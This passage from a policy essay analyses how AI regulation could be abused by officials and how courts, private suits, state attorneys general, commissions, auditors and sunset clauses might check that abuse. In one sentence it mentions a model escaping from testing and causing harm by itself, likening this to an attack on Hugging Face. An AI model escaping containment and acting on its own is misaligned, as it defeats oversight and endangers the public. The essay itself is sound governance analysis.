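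An automatic stay would suspend an order as soon as the company sued. Federal contracting already has one. If a company loses a bid for a contract and protests in time to the Government Accountability Office, an arm of Congress, work on the contract usually stops until the office decides, which it must do within 100 days. The contracting agency can override the stay by finding in writing that the work is urgent.

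An automatic stay of a withdrawal order could be disastrous. If A's model really did help people make biological weapons, A could file a short complaint and keep the model running while the judge read it. Every company would do so, because filing is far cheaper than a shutdown. Letting officials override the stay would solve this problem if the official were honest, but a hostile official could use the override to avoid the stay easily.

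A better solution is a temporary order like the one Anthropic proposes, which would take effect at once and lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. Federal courts already limit their own emergency orders this way, and one issued without hearing the other side normally lapses within 14 days. With the earlier figures, a ten-day limit would cut A's expected loss from defying a threat to 0.3 × $30 million × 10, or $90 million. A would no longer give up a lawsuit worth $500 million to avoid that loss.

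This answers most of the objection to stays, but a wrongly targeted company would still lose $300 million in those ten days. The official could also issue a new order on day 11, so the law would have to forbid a second order based on the same facts. Ten days may be too short for an honest agency to prove a complicated danger, particularly if A is slow to hand over its records. If so, the judge could grant one short extension. Automatic stays make more sense for fines or requests for old documents, where waiting seldom endangers anyone.

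A prompt hearing also helps only if the judge examines the evidence. The D.C. Circuit could have deferred to the Pentagon just as easily in ten days. Congress could therefore require the government to prove the danger and tell judges to decide the facts for themselves. The Supreme Court imposed similar requirements on film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland could keep a film out of cinemas only briefly before going to court, the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected, and the court had to decide promptly. In an earlier Maryland case, the first ruling had taken four months. Mark and Scher think courts would analyze limits on model releases as a similar kind of restraint, if the First Amendment protects models at all. Putting the burden of proof on the government would mean that judges put some dangerous models back on the market when the evidence was close.

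Mark and Scher worry instead about delays that hold back the regulator. They calculate that White House review and public comment can hold up a new AI rule for months, and that approval of a standard form for collecting information can take 208 days. They want Congress to exempt AI regulators from some of these steps. That would help an honest agency keep up with new models, but public comment is also when A can object that a rule seems designed to catch only A. Congress would give up less of that protection if it exempted urgent technical updates but kept the comment period for rules about which companies to cover.

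Some evidence of danger has to stay secret. A judge can read it in private, but usually cannot tell whether a test was sound without hearing from someone who understands the model. A closed hearing with A's lawyers present would be more reliable, but those lawyers would need security clearances, which the executive controls. The law could let the court appoint a technical expert and a lawyer to argue A's side. It could also bar the government from revoking their clearances during the case without the judge's consent.

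### Review of the European Commission

A company that the Commission orders to withdraw a model has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It can argue that the order is disproportionate, a fault the EU's highest court found in the Klubrádió case, or that the Commission did not hear the company or give reasons. It can also allege misuse of powers, meaning that officials used a power for a purpose other than the one the law gave it for. An order issued out of a grudge would qualify, but judges require objective and consistent evidence, which companies seldom have.

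Judges leave the Commission some room on complicated technical questions, but they still check whether its evidence is accurate and complete and supports its conclusion. The Court of Justice set out this standard in *Commission v. Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case. Judges can go further on fines and set the amount themselves. A general EU rule also requires officials to treat comparable companies equally. But A cannot escape a lawful order by showing that the Commission illegally spared B, which leaves a gap much like the one *Heckler* leaves in the United States.

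Quick relief may be harder to get in the EU than in Washington. The court can suspend a decision only if the company shows serious and irreparable harm, and lost revenue rarely counts unless it threatens the company's survival. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, sued in November 2023 over the Commission's decision to put it under stricter competition rules. In February 2024 the court's president refused to suspend the decision, and ByteDance lost the case that July, 244 days after suing, even under the court's fast procedure. A company that wins can sue the EU for its losses, which it could seldom do in the United States, but it must show that the Commission's breach was sufficiently serious.

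## Private lawsuits, states and independent bodies as enforcers

If the executive is protecting company B, someone else has to enforce the rules against company B. Legislators could give that job to private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, independent commissions or private auditors. An enforcer that can take action against B can usually take action against A too, so the same change may correct an unearned favor but also make unfair attacks easier.

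### Private suits and their record

A private right of action lets people outside government sue to enforce a law. Suppose an AI law required a weapons test before release and let any resident sue a developer that skipped it. If officials ignored B's missing test, a resident could ask a judge to order one, and the president could not fire the resident or withdraw the case. A would gain much less, because a suit against B would not lift an order against A, and more people could sue A than before.

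Citizens have long brought such suits under environmental law. The Clean Water Act of 1972 lets them sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice. They can win a court order and their legal fees, while any fine goes to the Treasury. When federal enforcement fell in the early 1980s, environmental groups filed many of these suits. The groups could easily prove violations because factories had to file public reports of their own discharges. The state AI laws keep incident reports secret, so a resident suing B would lack comparable evidence.

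The act bars a citizen's suit if the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation, which a friendly regulator can exploit. In 1992, two groups gave notice that they would sue Laidlaw, a company that had repeatedly released too much mercury into a South Carolina river. Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the groups could file. The settlement would probably have blocked the groups' suit if the act did not require diligence, but a federal judge found that the state had not been diligent, let the groups go ahead and eventually fined Laidlaw $405,800.

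Two state laws on fingerprints and face scans show what private lawsuits add to enforcement. Since 2008, Illinois has let people claim $1,000 or more from a company that collects such data without their consent, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one case. Texas has had a similar law since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it, and none sued until 2022. Private lawsuits can also threaten companies with excessive damages. The restaurant chain White Castle warned Illinois's highest court that it might owe $17 billion to about 9,500 workers if every fingerprint scan counted as a separate violation. The court ruled in 2023 that every scan did. In 2024, Illinois limited each person to one recovery. Even with that limit, paying $1,000 to each of 100 million users would cost an AI developer $100 billion.

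The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. Whistleblowers filed 979 such cases in the 2024 fiscal year. But the government can take over a case and dismiss it against the whistleblower's wishes. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that judges should allow this in all but the most exceptional cases. If an engineer sued B for selling the Pentagon a model with faked test results, an attorney general who favored B could end the suit. The attorney general would have to ask a judge to dismiss it, though, and that would leave a record, unlike a decision never to bring a case.

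### Why a risk of catastrophe may not be enough

Congress cannot give everyone the right to sue in federal court over a dangerous model. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages over the alerts because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the Court held that they had suffered no concrete harm because nobody outside the company had seen it. A resident who sued because B had skipped a test would be in much the same position as those 6,332 people.

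The Court still lets people sue for an order to prevent future harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Judges have occasionally accepted a very small risk when it falls on enough people. In 2006, the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule was about 1 in 200,000, but the group had nearly half a million members, so two or more of them would probably fall ill.

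An AI catastrophe could pose the same risk to each person and still fail this test. Suppose B's model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to an epidemic that strikes one person in 100. Each person's risk is again 1 in 200,000. The chance that at least one of 500,000 members falls ill is about 92 percent with the pesticide but only about 0.05 percent with the epidemic, because in an epidemic either thousands of members fall ill or none do. The expected number of victims is the same, but a judge could easily call the epidemic speculative.

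State courts do not have to follow the rule in *TransUnion* that plaintiffs must show concrete harm. Illinois courts, for example, let people sue over the unlawful collection of their fingerprints even if they suffered no other harm. A state could therefore let its residents sue when a firm skips a required safety test. Congress could also copy the False Claims Act, since the Supreme Court has held that whistleblowers may sue over the government's injury rather than their own. But if Congress copied the whole act, the attorney general could dismiss a case against a favored firm.

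### Private plaintiffs choose targets too

B's competitors may be best placed to sue it, because lost sales are a concrete harm. But they would have little interest in suing over a dangerous model that took no customers from them, and they might sue A over a trivial fault just before it launched a product. Weschle found that companies report their rivals' pollution, which suggests that competitors would use a power to sue.

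A wealthy person with a grudge can also choose who gets sued. The investor Peter Thiel, angry that the website Gawker had written about his private life, secretly paid for the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against it. A jury awarded Hogan $140 million in 2016, and Gawker went bankrupt. A president's ally could pay for suits against A in the same way, without involving any official.

A private plaintiff is still less dangerous to A than an official who can shut down a model in a day, because the plaintiff normally has to persuade a judge first. Legislators could reduce the danger further by limiting private suits to clear violations, such as a missing test or an unpublished report, and letting a developer end a suit by correcting the fault. They could also let plaintiffs win only court orders and modest legal fees, so that nobody would sue for a large payout. These limits would make the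 suits less useful against a developer that had run every test and released a dangerous model anyway.

### State attorneys general

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that the state attorney general enforces the frontier AI law in California, New York and Illinois. Voters elect all three attorneys general, so a president cannot dismiss them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini compares what the laws allow private people to do, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws' audit rules. The table adds the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

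| Law | Who can seek penalties for safety violations? | Can private people sue over them? | Does it require an outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | No express ban, and employees can sue over retaliation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | The bill does not provide for it | Yes, for large developers |

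If the federal government ignored an incident that B had failed to report, New York could fine B. That would partly offset the federal favoritism toward B, but none of the three states can order a model off the market under these laws, and none can cancel a federal order against A.

State officials can also pick targets for political reasons. In 2023, Texas's Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated the liberal group Media Matters after it criticized the social network X. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking his demand for the group's records because the group was likely to prove retaliation. That July, Missouri's Republican attorney general wrote to four AI companies about chatbot answers that ranked President Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. New York's Democratic attorneys general pursued ExxonMobil for four years over its accounting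 for climate costs. The company called the effort political and won at trial in 2019, though the verdict does not prove that the attorneys general had a political motive.

The evidence on whether attorneys general follow their party is mixed. They often do in disputes with the federal government. When attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws, only two of them were Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. They cooperate more against companies, as when a bipartisan group of 33 states jointly sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users. These cases can't show how often party loyalty decides whom they investigate, because nobody publishes a list of the companies they chose not to investigate.

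The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are all Democrats, so they may provide less protection than three independent enforcers would. If each had a 50 percent chance of ignoring B's violation, the chance that all three would ignore it would be 12.5 percent if they decided independently, but 50 percent if they all followed the same party line. They are more likely to act against a protected company if the president protecting it is a Republican rather than a Democrat. Enforcement would be more reliable if some Republican states passed similar laws.

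### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The executive order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. According to the Justice Department memo that set up the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), state-by-state regulation creates 50 different systems that are especially hard on startups.

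Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that an executive order cannot override state law by itself, so the government has to persuade a court. Manatt names California's SB 53 as a possible target, on the theory that its disclosure rules violate free speech. In *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, Baker Botts expects slow progress because the Commerce Department must first refer a law to the task force, which must then sue and win.

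A state, like a company, can give in to a threat before a judge decides whether the threat is lawful. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. The government argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies correct unintended racial disparities while permitting some discrimination that promotes diversity. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled. The suit may have hastened this, but legislators had already postponed the law once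 and were also under pressure from companies.

Unlike the executive order, the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. Congress could stop states from enforcing some of their AI laws. Its July text covers laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. In exchange, attorneys general in every state could opt in and sue under the federal act for up to $1 million per violation per day. The number of possible enforcers would rise from three to at least 50, but the federal government could stop all of them.

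Once the U.S. attorney general sued B, no state could file its own suit over the same violations, and any existing state suit would pause. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. The bill does not require the attorney general to pursue the federal case diligently, so one who wanted to protect B could sue it, let the case sit for years and then settle cheaply, as South Carolina tried to do for Laidlaw.

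The bill also lets a Commerce Department official raise the size thresholds by regulation. If higher thresholds freed B from the federal duties, the states still could not impose their own, because the ban on state rules covers AI developers of any size. No frontier safety law would then apply to B in these three areas.

Trahan's November outline would remove much of this problem by letting states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal act does. But if the Commerce Department decided which state laws qualify, an official could approve the laws of the states that went after A and reject the law of the one that went after B.

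Congress could write a single set of duties and let every state enforce them without a federal veto. This would address companies' reasonable complaint about conflicting rules. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that CCIA, the technology trade association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The text of SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly takes a similar approach. A developer may comply by following a federal standard that Illinois has approved, but breaking that standard then violates Illinois law. The state could therefore sue B even if Washington did not. A would still have the most to fear if its enemies were in state government, since one hostile attorney general could start a case.

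### Independent commissions after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to protect some regulators from the president by giving commissioners fixed terms and allowing their removal only for misconduct or neglect. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes the stated reason, that her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire her, and overruled the 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners.

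The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains how far the ruling probably reaches. The majority held that an agency uses executive power when it writes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them for the government. Any official with those powers must answer to the president. The decision formally covers only the FTC, but members of dozens of other commissions now have little legal protection against removal. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. An AI commission with the power to license or withdraw models would have no such history.

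Giving enforcement power to a commission instead of a cabinet secretary is a common remedy for political enforcement, but the ruling weakens it. A president who wanted to punish a disfavored firm could dismiss commissioners until the rest agreed. The Court left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials, such as agency judges. The Senate can still reject nominees, and Congress can still set procedures.

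The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority for a commission's decisions. If an AI commission had five seats, with no more than three for the president's party, and needed four votes to withdraw a model, then withdrawing a disfavored firm's model would take at least one vote from outside that party. The rule would have to require four votes even when seats were vacant. Otherwise, the president could fire the two members from outside the party and let the other three decide. In July 2026, only two FTC members voted on whether to seek public comment on a proposed statement about state AI laws.

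Even a careful rule would fix only one of the two failures. With two members gone, the commission could not withdraw any model, so B would be as safe from enforcement as A. The Federal Election Commission has six seats and needs four votes to act, and by May 2025 it had too few members to act against anyone. An inability to act is tolerable when the violation is a late campaign report, but it could be disastrous when a model is helping people make weapons.

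Congress could place an independent monitor in the legislative branch, for example in the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. The office could compare how regulators treated A and B and publish the results. It could not order either company to do anything, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove.

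### Who licenses the auditors

An outside auditor can produce evidence about B that officials would prefer not to have. Under the Illinois text, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor and must publish a summary and an edited copy of the auditor's report. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. No official licenses the auditor, so officials cannot put A's auditor out of business by revoking a license.

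A developer that chooses its own auditor may pick the one least likely to find fault. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit than auditors whom factories chose and paid. The factories they inspected also cut their pollution. The benefit might be smaller for AI audits, which rely more on judgment than pollution readings do, but random assignment would still stop both the developer and the government from choosing a favorite.

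The FRONTIER Act gives the government more control. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by a Commerce Department official whom the secretary appoints. The official would have to revoke the license if new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete, and would usually have to do so if a model the verifier had approved proved to have inadequate protections. Both conditions leave room for judgment, so an official could use them against the verifier that had cleared A, forcing A to find another or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The same official could license a lenient verifier for B.

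Victims would have trouble correcting that favoritism through lawsuits. The bill protects a licensed verifier from suits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection might persuade qualified firms to take on dangerous work, but it would also remove a reason for them to be careful. Congress could reduce the government's influence over verifiers by requiring a court to approve any license revocation and by assigning verifiers at random.

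### Ball's competing private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to set safety standards and check that developers meet them. A developer could choose to be certified by one of these bodies or by none. Certified developers would be protected from injury lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards against lowering their standards to attract business.

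The system is voluntary, which limits what a hostile official could do to A. The official could withdraw authorization from the body that certified A, but A could move to another body or keep selling its models without the legal protection. In the earlier formula, *L* would be the value of that protection instead of the company's entire revenue. An unearned certificate would be more valuable to B than a regulator's ordinary inaction, because it would also block suits by some of the people B's model had harmed.

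Anton Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports the general idea but doubts that it would control the most dangerous systems. A developer that expected its next model to transform the world might not care about later lawsuits and could opt out. The government would still need its own experts for such cases, but it might let that expertise decay while private bodies handled the routine work.

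Leicht also explains how security concerns could bring back favoritism. The government might exempt developers "in the government's good graces" because their secrets were too sensitive for private inspectors, leaving their rivals under stricter rules. Or it might impose costly security standards on the private bodies and so control which ones could operate. There could be honest reasons for both measures, since a verifier with access to a model's weights would attract spies. Leicht's last objection is that Ball's plan relies on injury law staying threatening enough that developers want to escape it. Politicians would then have less reason to improve that law, and joining the plan would be less voluntary than it seems.

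### Injury suits as a substitute for a regulator

Tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, already applies to AI developers and needs no AI regulator. If someone died because B was careless with its model, the family could sue in state court even if every federal official favored B. The FRONTIER Act would preserve general laws that do not single out AI developers, and the Illinois text leaves existing remedies in place. Dickinson's case for relying on general law is strongest for tort suits.

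Ball doubts that these suits can govern the development of frontier models. Most cases end without a trial, so they give other developers little guidance, and juries sometimes award very different sums for similar injuries. Ball estimates that only about half of the money reaches victims. He argues that a developer cannot foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model, and points out that fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company for a criminal's use of its network. He would keep liability when a model escapes from testing and causes harm by itself, which is close to what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

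Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Suppose B is worth $50 billion and its model contributes to $1 trillion of damage. Victims could recover at most 5 percent before B ran out of money, so B would have too little reason to prevent the disaster. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a catastrophe it could never pay for. B would then have to pay before a catastrophe happened, but only if such an accident came first and a court could estimate the larger risk.

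The executive can still help B in these cases. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor can escape some suits over a design if it followed reasonably precise specifications the government had approved. A 2002 law also lets the Department of Homeland Security limit the liability of companies whose antiterrorism products it has approved. If the department approved B's model for detecting biological attacks and left A's application unanswered, only B would have that protection after an attack. A could challenge the delay, but an official's decision made years before the attack might limit victims' claims against B.

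## Expiry dates, deadlines and duties to give reasons

Legislators can also restrain officials without creating another enforcer by making a power or an order expire. A "sunset" can end a whole statute or program on a set date, end one power while the rest of the statute stays in force, or end a single order, as with the temporary orders in the FRONTIER Act.

An expiry date on each order helps a targeted company sooner than an expiry date on the power to issue orders. Suppose officials abuse a power to order AI models withdrawn, and use it against company A in March 2028. If each order ends after ten days unless a judge extends it, A's model could be back within two weeks. If the orders have no time limit but the power expires in January 2030, A may wait 22 months. The power's expiry date still matters to other companies, because Congress can refuse to renew a power that officials have abused.

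### Emergency powers and the veto that Congress lost

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that a temporary law suits a problem legislators do not yet understand, since they can act early and decide again with better information. An end date also shifts power from the president to Congress. The president can veto a bill that takes back a permanent power, but cannot veto Congress's failure to renew a temporary one.

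The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets an end date for emergencies, but without this advantage. A president who declares an emergency gains powers from many other statutes, including the power to impose economic sanctions. POGO, a government watchdog group, lists three original safeguards: an emergency would end after a year unless renewed, both houses of Congress could end it without the president's signature, and Congress would regularly consider whether to end it.

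Congress lost the power to end emergencies by a vote the president could not veto because of an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha, a student, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him stay. The law let either chamber of Congress reject such decisions, and the House rejected his, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, which must go to the president for signature or veto. The same reasoning applied to the emergencies act. In 1985, according to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress replaced the old vote with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

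The table assumes that every member votes and that the president wants to keep the power.

| Arrangement | Votes that opponents need to end the power |
|---|---|
| Emergency under the original 1976 act | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate |
| Emergency under the act today, or any permanent power | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, to override a veto |
| Power that expires unless Congress renews it | 218 in the House against renewal, or 41 senators who refuse to end debate |

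In 2019, both houses of Congress voted to end President Trump's border emergency but could not override his veto, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts. A congressional count cited by Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion site, lists 16 resolutions to end an emergency. Only one became law, the resolution President Biden signed in 2023 to end the COVID-19 emergency.

The yearly expiry has failed because the president can renew an emergency alone by publishing a notice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 91 declarations under the act by February 2026, more than half of them still in effect. In November, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended an emergency that President Carter had declared 47 years earlier. The stated reason is that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", a phrase that earlier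 presidents also used in their notices.

The regular votes have not worked either. The statute, reprinted in the House Manual, requires each house to "meet to consider a vote" every six months. Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that both houses treat this as optional. In April 2025, the Senate passed a resolution, printed in the Congressional Record, to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. House leaders had already blocked a quick House vote by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the 2025 session did not count as calendar days.

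Some reformers would end national emergencies unless Congress approves them by a deadline. The ARTICLE ONE Act would allow 30 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would allow 20 days on which Congress is in session. A June 2026 text of the ARTICLE ONE Act from the U.S. House of Representatives also restricts new declarations after Congress has failed to approve one. Without such a rule, a president could declare the same emergency again.

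### What Congress changed when surveillance powers were about to expire

Surveillance powers are a better test of end dates, because only Congress can renew them. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) traces three powers that Congress created in 2001 and 2004, mostly in the Patriot Act. The best known, section 215, let the government obtain court orders for business records and "any tangible thing". The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) covers section 702, which let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target.

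| Renewal | Powers | New end date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Patriot Act | End of 2009 | The government had to show why records were relevant, and recipients could challenge orders in court |
| 2010 and 2011 | Patriot Act | June 2015, after shorter extensions | None of substance |
| 2012 | Section 702 | End of 2017 | None of substance |
| 2015 | Patriot Act | December 2019, later March 2020 | A ban on collecting records in bulk |
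| 2018 | Section 702 | End of 2023, later April 2024 | Rules for searching the data, including limits on the FBI |
| 2024 | Section 702 | April 2026, later June 2026 | Stricter FBI rules, but more companies had to assist and agencies could collect more kinds of information |

Congress made its largest cut only after a leak. From 2006, the government used section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Some members of Congress received classified briefings, but Congress renewed the power in 2010 and 2011 without stopping the practice. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed it in 2013. When section 215 came up for renewal in 2015, opponents of bulk collection could withhold their votes. The section lapsed for one day before Congress banned bulk collection.

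An end date therefore helps most when legislators know how officials have used the power. To review an AI law, Congress would need to know how many requests, delays and orders each company had received, and the public would need at least a summary. Without this information, members might renew the power out of habit. They did so with one of the three powers Liu describes, after the Justice Department admitted in 2009 that it had never used that power.

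The number of changes made to a law is also a poor measure of their effect. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that Congress made 56 changes in 2024 and that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers. FBI searches for Americans' data under section 702 fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 law may explain only part of the fall, because it codified approval procedures that the FBI had already adopted.

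In 2026, section 702's end date let legislators withhold a power from a president they distrusted. Congress extended the section by six weeks on April 30, with a House vote of 261–111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily. Section 702 expired on June 12.

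But the surveillance continued because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, court authorizations already in force last until their own end dates. The current one runs until March 17, 2027, 278 days after the law expired. A similar clause in an AI law could keep an order against A in force long after Congress ended the power behind it.

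An executive may also replace the expired power with another. Six days before section 702 lapsed, two Republican committee chairmen asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap.

Supporters of section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress arrives in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which would make it hard for members to reject the renewal without rejecting the whole bill. More than 25 civil society groups oppose the plan and want the government to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. The question was still open on November 18.

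### What American states learned from scheduled reviews

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s. These laws gave each agency an end date and required legislators to review the agency before extending it. In a survey published in 1990, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their systems. The reviews took a lot of work, and states abolished few important agencies.

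Licensing rules have been especially hard to repeal. In 2015, the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. License holders lobby to keep rules that limit competition, and the people who would gain from repeal seldom organize. Large AI developers might similarly defend a license that kept startups out.

State reviews have had more success at changing how agencies work. Texas has kept its system since 1977, and a permanent commission with its own staff examines agencies and proposes legislation. An AI law could likewise pair its end date with a review by the Government Accountability Office, so that Congress would not depend on the regulator's own account of its work.

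### S. 2938's seven years and congressional override

S. 2938, the testing bill before the U.S. Congress, would end its program seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. If the bill became law in early 2027, the president elected in 2028 could use the program for a full term without a renewal. Seven years is about 21 times the 120-day lead in the earlier example, so officials could delay 21 of A's models, one after another, before Congress had to vote on renewal.

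The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would have to include test results and ideas for licensing, but it would not have to list how many requests each company received. Congress could require those figures too. It could also make the ban on releasing a model without joining the program expire after two years, so that every Congress would have to decide whether to renew it. The tests could continue without an end date.

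The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction on a particular model. Under *Chadha*, the override would have to go to the president like any other bill. If the president vetoed it, A would need the votes of two thirds of each house, and legislators who represented B would have little reason to help.

Congress could instead make each restriction lapse after 30 days unless it passed a law to extend it. With the earlier figures, A would still lose $900 million. Even if the model was dangerous, 41 senators could put it back on the market by refusing to end debate. A law that kept A's model off the market by name might also face a challenge under the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish someone without a trial. A judge is better placed than Congress to decide about one model in ten days, but Congress is the better judge of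 whether officials should keep the power.

### When expiry removes a rule that people need

In July 2023, the Department of Homeland Security lost its power to enforce security rules at high-risk chemical plants because the program behind them lapsed. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The department had to stop its mandatory inspections and could no longer use the program to check workers' names against terrorist records. Two years later, Congress had still not restored it.

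The danger of letting a law expire depends on what continues after its end date. Michigan Public (2026) quotes Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, who said the lapse of section 702 was clearly not a "horrific risk" but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible. Surveillance under section 702 could continue for nine months after the lapse. An AI incident-reporting law might have no such extension, so developers could stop reporting the day after it expired.

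A president could also use the end date to help B, since vetoing the renewal would be enough to free B from every safety duty. Or the president could threaten a veto unless Congress removed the law's protections for companies, and members who feared letting the law lapse might agree. Each renewal would also give B another chance to lobby for an exemption.

Congress could avoid much of this by making tests and incident reports permanent and putting an end date only on the power to block models. The limits on officials should not expire either. If the whole FRONTIER Act ended, for example, its clause barring officials from using other powers for the same purpose would end too, while the export-control laws would remain.

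### Approval by default

If a law automatically approved any application left unanswered for, say, 60 days, A could release its model even if the official never replied. But the official could also help B by letting the deadline pass, and B's dangerous model would reach the market without anyone signing an approval.

Even an honest agency would miss some deadlines. Suppose it receives 20 applications a year and misses the deadline for 10 percent of them. If one model in 20 is dangerous, approving late applications by default would release a dangerous model about once every ten years. Deadlines may also lead reviewers to rush. In a 2008 study, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the two months before a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data. Drugs were not approved automatically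 when the FDA missed one of those deadlines, so default approval could put reviewers under more pressure.

Officials can evade a deadline by asking the applicant to start again. Under the Clean Water Act, a state loses its say over a dam's license if it does not act within a year. California and Oregon agreed with one dam owner that it would withdraw and resubmit its request every year, an arrangement that lasted more than a decade until the D.C. Circuit rejected it in 2019. An AI developer that fears its regulator might also agree to restart its application.

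If the regulator misses its deadline, it would be safer to send the application to a different decision-maker. An outside laboratory could have 14 days to test the model, and a judge could decide any dispute. The law would have to forbid the regulator from restarting the deadline and allow it only one request for missing information. The laboratory would still need enough staff, and a poor test could lead to the approval of a dangerous model.

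### Published criteria

If officials publish their criteria before they know which models will fail, they have less freedom to invent a reason for acting against A. The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. Congress applies this idea to its size thresholds. A Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the decision and its basis. An increase could not take effect for at least 180 days, which would give rivals time to object that it was designed to exempt B.

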